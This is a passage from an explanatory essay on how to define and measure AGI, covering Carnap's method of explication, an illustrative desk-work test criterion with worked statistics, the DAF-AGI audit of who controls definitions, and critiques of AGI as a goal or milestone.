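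The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a method for this called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. In 1950 he listed four qualities to look for in the replacement. It should be similar to the old concept, exact, and fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state general laws or reach other results. The fourth quality is simplicity, which decides between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

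Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, discusses one of Carnap's examples, the word "fish". The everyday concept, which once included whales, works well for selling fish. Biologists replaced it with one that covers, roughly, cold-blooded animals that have backbones and live in water. Leaving out whales made the new concept less similar to the old one but more fruitful, because the remaining animals have more in common.

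The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. Astronomers had found several objects orbiting the Sun that resembled the nine known planets, but had no agreed rule for which of them to call planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Of the nine, only Pluto lost its status. More observations of Pluto could not have settled whether it was a planet until astronomers chose a rule.

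Carnap held that no single replacement is the correct one and that different replacements can coexist for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes how he applied this to the claim that evidence "confirms" a theory. Suppose an experiment raises the probability of a theory from 1% to 20%. It has confirmed the theory in the sense of adding support, but not in the sense of making it likely to be true. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap explained that some of these assumptions are about added support and others are about high probability, so the absurd result no longer follows once the two senses are separated.

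People may disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they use "general" differently. Those who use it to mean a wide range of abilities and those who use it to mean the ability to learn could agree about every test result and still reach opposite conclusions.

Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Someone who wonders whether a machine really understands anything learns little from its success rate at office work. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague. That reply won't satisfy someone with a clear question about machine consciousness. But a court or a forecasting website has to reach a decision, so it benefits from replacing the original question with one it can decide.

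Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They reject most definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because those abilities aren't truly general. Carnap's standards also make this objection less important, because the new concept only has to be similar to the old one. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be divided, and physicists kept the word after they had split atoms. Goldfeder and colleagues' objection to OpenAI's charter is more serious. They say nobody can assess a system against it because the set of tasks keeps growing, which is a good reason to put a date on the list of tasks.

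An examiner has to know what the definition is for before choosing its details. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, distinguishes four purposes. A definition for settling disputes must lead different judges to the same verdict. One that only provides a common vocabulary can be much vaguer. A definition for forecasting needs to follow a measurable trend, and one that triggers safety measures should do so early, even if this causes some false alarms.

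### An illustrative criterion

Suppose a forecasting website wants to settle whether AI can take over almost any desk job, including one whose duties change. This version of AGI leaves out physical work. The criterion below would make the question possible to settle, though other people could reasonably choose different numbers.

| What to specify | Choice in this example | What would otherwise be unclear |
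|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 tasks in each of ten areas: nine fields of desk work as people did it in 2026, and one area for learning | Whether "most work" means the work of 2026 or whatever people are still paid for later |
| Comparison group | Workers with three years' experience, who do the same tasks with the same instructions and software | Whether the AI must match a beginner, an ordinary professional or a star |
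| Success rate | At least as high as the workers' average | How often the AI may fail |
| Weak areas | No more than 15 percentage points below the workers in any area | Whether strengths can hide a serious weakness |
| New tasks | Examiners write the tasks after the developer submits the finished system | Whether the AI is solving problems or recalling answers |
| Cost, time and help | No more than a worker costs, the same deadline, and no human help after the instructions | Whether an unaffordable, slow or closely supervised system counts |
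| Error margin | Results must clear each mark by more than the 95% margin of error | Whether a narrow pass was luck |
| Testing | An organisation with no stake in the result runs the test, and another audits it | Whether developers can grade their own systems |
| Revision | A new version every two years, published before anyone takes it | Whether someone has moved the goalposts |

Graders decide whether a client would accept the work, without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. If the workers succeed at 80% of the tasks in every area, the AI needs at least 80% on average and at least 65% in each area. Basing the required score on the workers' results allows for faulty tasks. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, the workers fail them too, which lowers the required score.

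For the learning area, examiners invent 20 office procedures, such as an unfamiliar accounting system. The workers and the AI spend a week learning each one and do 20 tasks with it a week later. A system that keeps no memory from one day to the next would probably do badly, however much it knew at the start. Burnell and colleagues also recommend varying the format of tasks, because quirks of format can raise or lower scores for both people and AI.

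The criterion includes a deadline because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, a correct answer can come too late to be useful. A system that books a flight in one minute is worth much more than one that takes six hours. The criterion also rules out human help, because definitions of AGI often leave unclear whether a system that needs prompting at every step would qualify. Finally, it tests only what the developer submits. Some people argue that today's models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right software around them, but the criterion follows Todd, who replies that building this software is a large part of the challenge and that AGI doesn't exist until somebody has built it.

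The margin of error determines how many tasks the examiners need. If the AI succeeds at a proportion p of n tasks and the workers succeed at a proportion q of the same number, the 95% margin on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ n)

With 400 tasks in an area, the margin is about 6 points, so the AI must score about 71% to show that it is above 65%. With only 100 tasks, it would need about 76%. But if each task takes a worker five hours at $50 an hour, paying one worker to do each task costs $1 million for 4,000 tasks, compared with $250,000 for 1,000.

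The formula assumes that the results on different tasks are independent, which isn't true in the learning area. An AI that misunderstands one of the invented procedures may fail all 20 tasks that use it. In the worst case, the 400 tasks provide no more information than 20 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 23 points. The examiners would do better to invent more procedures and set fewer tasks on each.

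Adding more tasks doesn't reduce every kind of error. Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: badly made tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended ability, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different answers to the same question. A larger sample mainly reduces the error from randomness, so independent auditors have to look for the other two problems.

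The rule for revision comes from Aguilera Briones, who considers a definition fully stable only if its threshold is fixed in advance, its changes are recorded and apply only to later tests, and old results can still be interpreted. The last condition is hard to meet. The ARC Prize Foundation announced and explained the change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, but scores on the two still can't be compared directly. The examiners in this example could address the problem by giving a few systems both versions of the test.

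### Two systems that fail

Finch and Heron are hypothetical systems that take this test. Finch succeeds at 90% of the tasks in each of the nine fields of work but at only 40% of the learning tasks. Heron succeeds at 82% or more of the tasks in every area but uses a lot of computing power.

| | Required | Finch | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| Lowest area | 65% | 40% | 82% |
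| Cost per task | $250 or less | $20 | $900 |
| Verdict | | Fails | Fails |

Finch does better than the workers on average and costs less than a tenth as much, but it fails because it is weak at learning. This is the right verdict for the website's question, since a system that can't learn a new procedure can't take over a job whose duties change. But Finch could already do most of the existing tasks in nine fields for very little money, so a labour ministry that waited for a pass before planning any retraining might wait too long.

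Heron fails only on cost. If the price of computing halves every year, Heron's cost per task will fall from $900 to $225 in two years, and it will then pass without becoming more capable. Someone interested only in what machines can do would leave out the cost limit and pass Heron today. A drug company short of chemists might also pay $900 for work it couldn't otherwise get done. The examiners should therefore publish the scores and costs with the verdict, so that people with other purposes can apply their own limits.

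If a third system passed, the result would show that it could do a broad sample of 2026 desk work, and learn some new procedures, about as reliably as experienced workers and for no more money. The result wouldn't show that companies would use the system, that the law would let them, or that the economy would grow faster. The system might also make fewer mistakes than people but more disastrous ones. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as take risks, and this criterion measures only what it can do.

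The criterion is much more exact than "AGI", but it is less simple and may not be fruitful. To find out whether it is fruitful, researchers would have to check whether systems that pass the million-dollar examination do better in real jobs than systems that fail. If they don't, the results will be of little interest, even though they are precise.

### Who writes and certifies the definition

Even a precise criterion can be unfair if the company that benefits from meeting it also wrote it and may change it. Aguilera Briones therefore designed a framework, DAF-AGI, that examines both a definition's wording and the people in charge of it.

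The framework rates the wording as low, partial or high on five points: whether different judges could test it and agree, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies how independently the system must work, whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the ratings into a total because this would hide the differences the framework is meant to reveal.

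| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear about independence | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

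None of the definitions rates highly for stability. The popular definition, AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, rates lowest overall, mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The audit has no ratings, because an author's interest in a definition doesn't make it wrong. For the charter, it records that OpenAI wrote the definition, has a financial interest in whether AGI is declared, appointed nobody to certify that a system has met the definition, and can revise it internally. The expert panel in the 2025 agreement with Microsoft improved certification, but the public still had no way to appeal.

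Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that use definitions written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive only about 1.12% of its AI investment, and they have little influence over the standards they adopt. If one of them passed a law that referred to an American company's current definition of AGI, the company could change what the law covered by revising that definition. The country would need experts who could test the imported definition, challenge it and refuse a revision, though it wouldn't need to write its own.

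The audit is the most useful part of the framework, because most proposals for measuring AGI include nothing like it. The ratings are less well supported, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. Some ratings could easily differ. For example, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues gets a high rating for being testable, although they accept that two careful graders could reach different totals.

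Aguilera Briones also applied the framework to a claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and found that only the loosest definition in the table supported it. But the claim was his own reconstruction of a common argument, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the result doesn't apply to Astra. He acknowledges these limits and his professional interest in governments adopting his ideas.

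### The case against AGI as a goal or a milestone

Some researchers think a better criterion would make matters worse. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that using one contested word for a goal makes people think they agree when they don't, hides value choices behind what looks like a technical question, and lets money or luck decide which goals researchers pursue.

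Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for the habit of postponing hard decisions by calling a tool general. Suppose a hospital wants software to read chest scans. Its doctors can decide which diseases matter, how many missed cases are acceptable and which patients to test it on. The developer of a system meant to do everything can put off all these decisions. Engineers then can't test the system under its normal operating conditions, because nobody has decided what those are. Calling the system "general" doesn't specify them, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight different meanings of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and the ability to cope with unseen cases.

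They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many at once and involve more of the people AI affects. They accept that a better definition of AGI might avoid these problems. But people like AGI as a goal largely because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also expect the words "general" and "intelligence" to encourage exaggerated claims however carefully researchers define them. If a system met the criterion above, for example, journalists could easily announce AGI without mentioning the nine conditions.

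This argument is strong against organising a whole field around AGI, but weaker against measuring whether a system meets a particular definition, since people can measure that without wanting such a system. The goal suggested for anyone who insists on a single one, supporting and benefiting human beings, is at least as vague as AGI and would need just as much work to measure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 a kind of AGI. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project scientists could not mistake an explosion for anything else, and the bomb affected the war at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects, because no level of ability stands out as the one that matters and the economic effects depend on decades of adoption.

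They find a flaw in every kind of definition. If AGI is defined by its effects, nobody can recognise it in time to act. If it is defined by human-like thinking inside the machine, nobody can observe that thinking directly. If it is defined by test results, developers will build systems that pass the tests without being useful. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses, governments or safety researchers do.

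Narayanan and Kapoor classify the charter's definition as based on effects, because doing a job depends on what society allows. An AI could know more than any medical researcher and still be unable to do the job if nobody let it run experiments on patients. The illustrative criterion avoids this difficulty by testing separate tasks under fixed conditions, but passing those tests wouldn't show that an AI could do the whole job.

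They also argue that people confuse an AI's capability with its power. Capability is what the system can do when someone gives it a problem, while power depends on what people let it control, such as a bank account or a laboratory. People can therefore keep a very capable system under supervision. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as marking the moment humanity loses control, but the argument assumes that everyone with access to such a system will supervise it properly.

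Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI has no practical consequences is too strong, since the Microsoft–OpenAI contract once attached large ones to it. They would presumably answer that the companies created those consequences themselves and later appear to have removed them. They also accept that they could be wrong about AI improving itself without limit, and they want an early warning system for that. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't provide one, because AGI could arrive long before or long after AI starts improving itself rapidly.

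### Separate thresholds for separate purposes

An early warning system for self-improvement would be one threshold designed for a single purpose. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests others. She thinks people who expect AI to change everything at some point should name the development they have in mind and explain why it would matter. The development might be fully automated AI research, which could lead to very rapid progress; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses; AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips; or AI that deserves moral consideration. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra also calls for clearer milestones and rejects the claim that AGI is already here.

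AI companies already use separate thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of dangerous ability at which the company must take further precautions, whether or not anyone calls the system AGI. The abilities they cover include carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

A threshold for cyberattacks needs different rules from the criterion for desk work. Suppose an AI breaks into well-defended computer networks in only one attempt out of 20, and each attempt costs $900. An employer would reject a worker with that record, but a criminal gang could expect one successful break-in for every $18,000 it spent. The required success rate should therefore be low and the cost limit high. There should be no minimum for other abilities, because an AI that lacks them can still shut down a power station. The examiners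 should also accept more false alarms, since an unnecessary precaution usually does less harm than a successful attack.

A threshold for AI research would need a different measure, such as how much faster a laboratory makes progress with the system than without it. Finch might do well despite its poor memory for new procedures if the research mostly involved familiar programming. Heron's cost might not matter either, because a laboratory could earn many times $900 from one good idea.

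Separate thresholds don't settle who decides whether a system has crossed them. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changing the rules. Anthropic also certifies its own systems, although it publishes risk reports and a list of changes and says it wants independent external review. Both companies have a financial interest in the decisions they make about their own systems. Separate thresholds can also miss a danger that nobody thought to set a threshold for.

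### What a shared term is still good for

Toner thinks "AGI" was a useful term in the early 2000s, when AI could do little more than filter spam or read postcodes. It referred to something far more capable, and the exact definition hardly mattered. She compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge close up. Today's systems are inside the cloud, beyond some definitions of AGI and well short of others, so the term now causes confusion. She would have given it up in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

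But not everyone needs a precise criterion for AGI. An engineer deciding whether to release a model next week does, but a minister planning schools for the 2040s, or a voter who wants to know what AI companies are trying to build, may be better served by a rough word for AI that can do almost anything a person can. Toner recommends describing vivid, concrete outcomes to such people. She is also willing to use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, although that term is just as vague as "AGI".

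A shared term also draws attention to breadth, which separate thresholds can miss. In the earlier example of a product that takes ten tasks, making one task free raises output by only about 11%, even if the workers move to the other nine. Nine studies, each of a different task, would therefore all show a modest effect, but making all nine tasks free at once raises output tenfold. Researchers therefore have to ask how many kinds of work the same AI, or collection of AIs, can do together, and "general" is the natural word for that breadth.

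Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a strong consensus on one goal can be crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. Climate policy also combines a broad term with exact criteria. "Global warming" names the problem for the public, while the Paris Agreement sets temperature limits in degrees and national laws limit emissions in tonnes. A law on AI could use "AGI" in its title for the same purpose, provided that the clause imposing duties on a company specified the tasks, the comparison group, the cost limit and the people who would decide.
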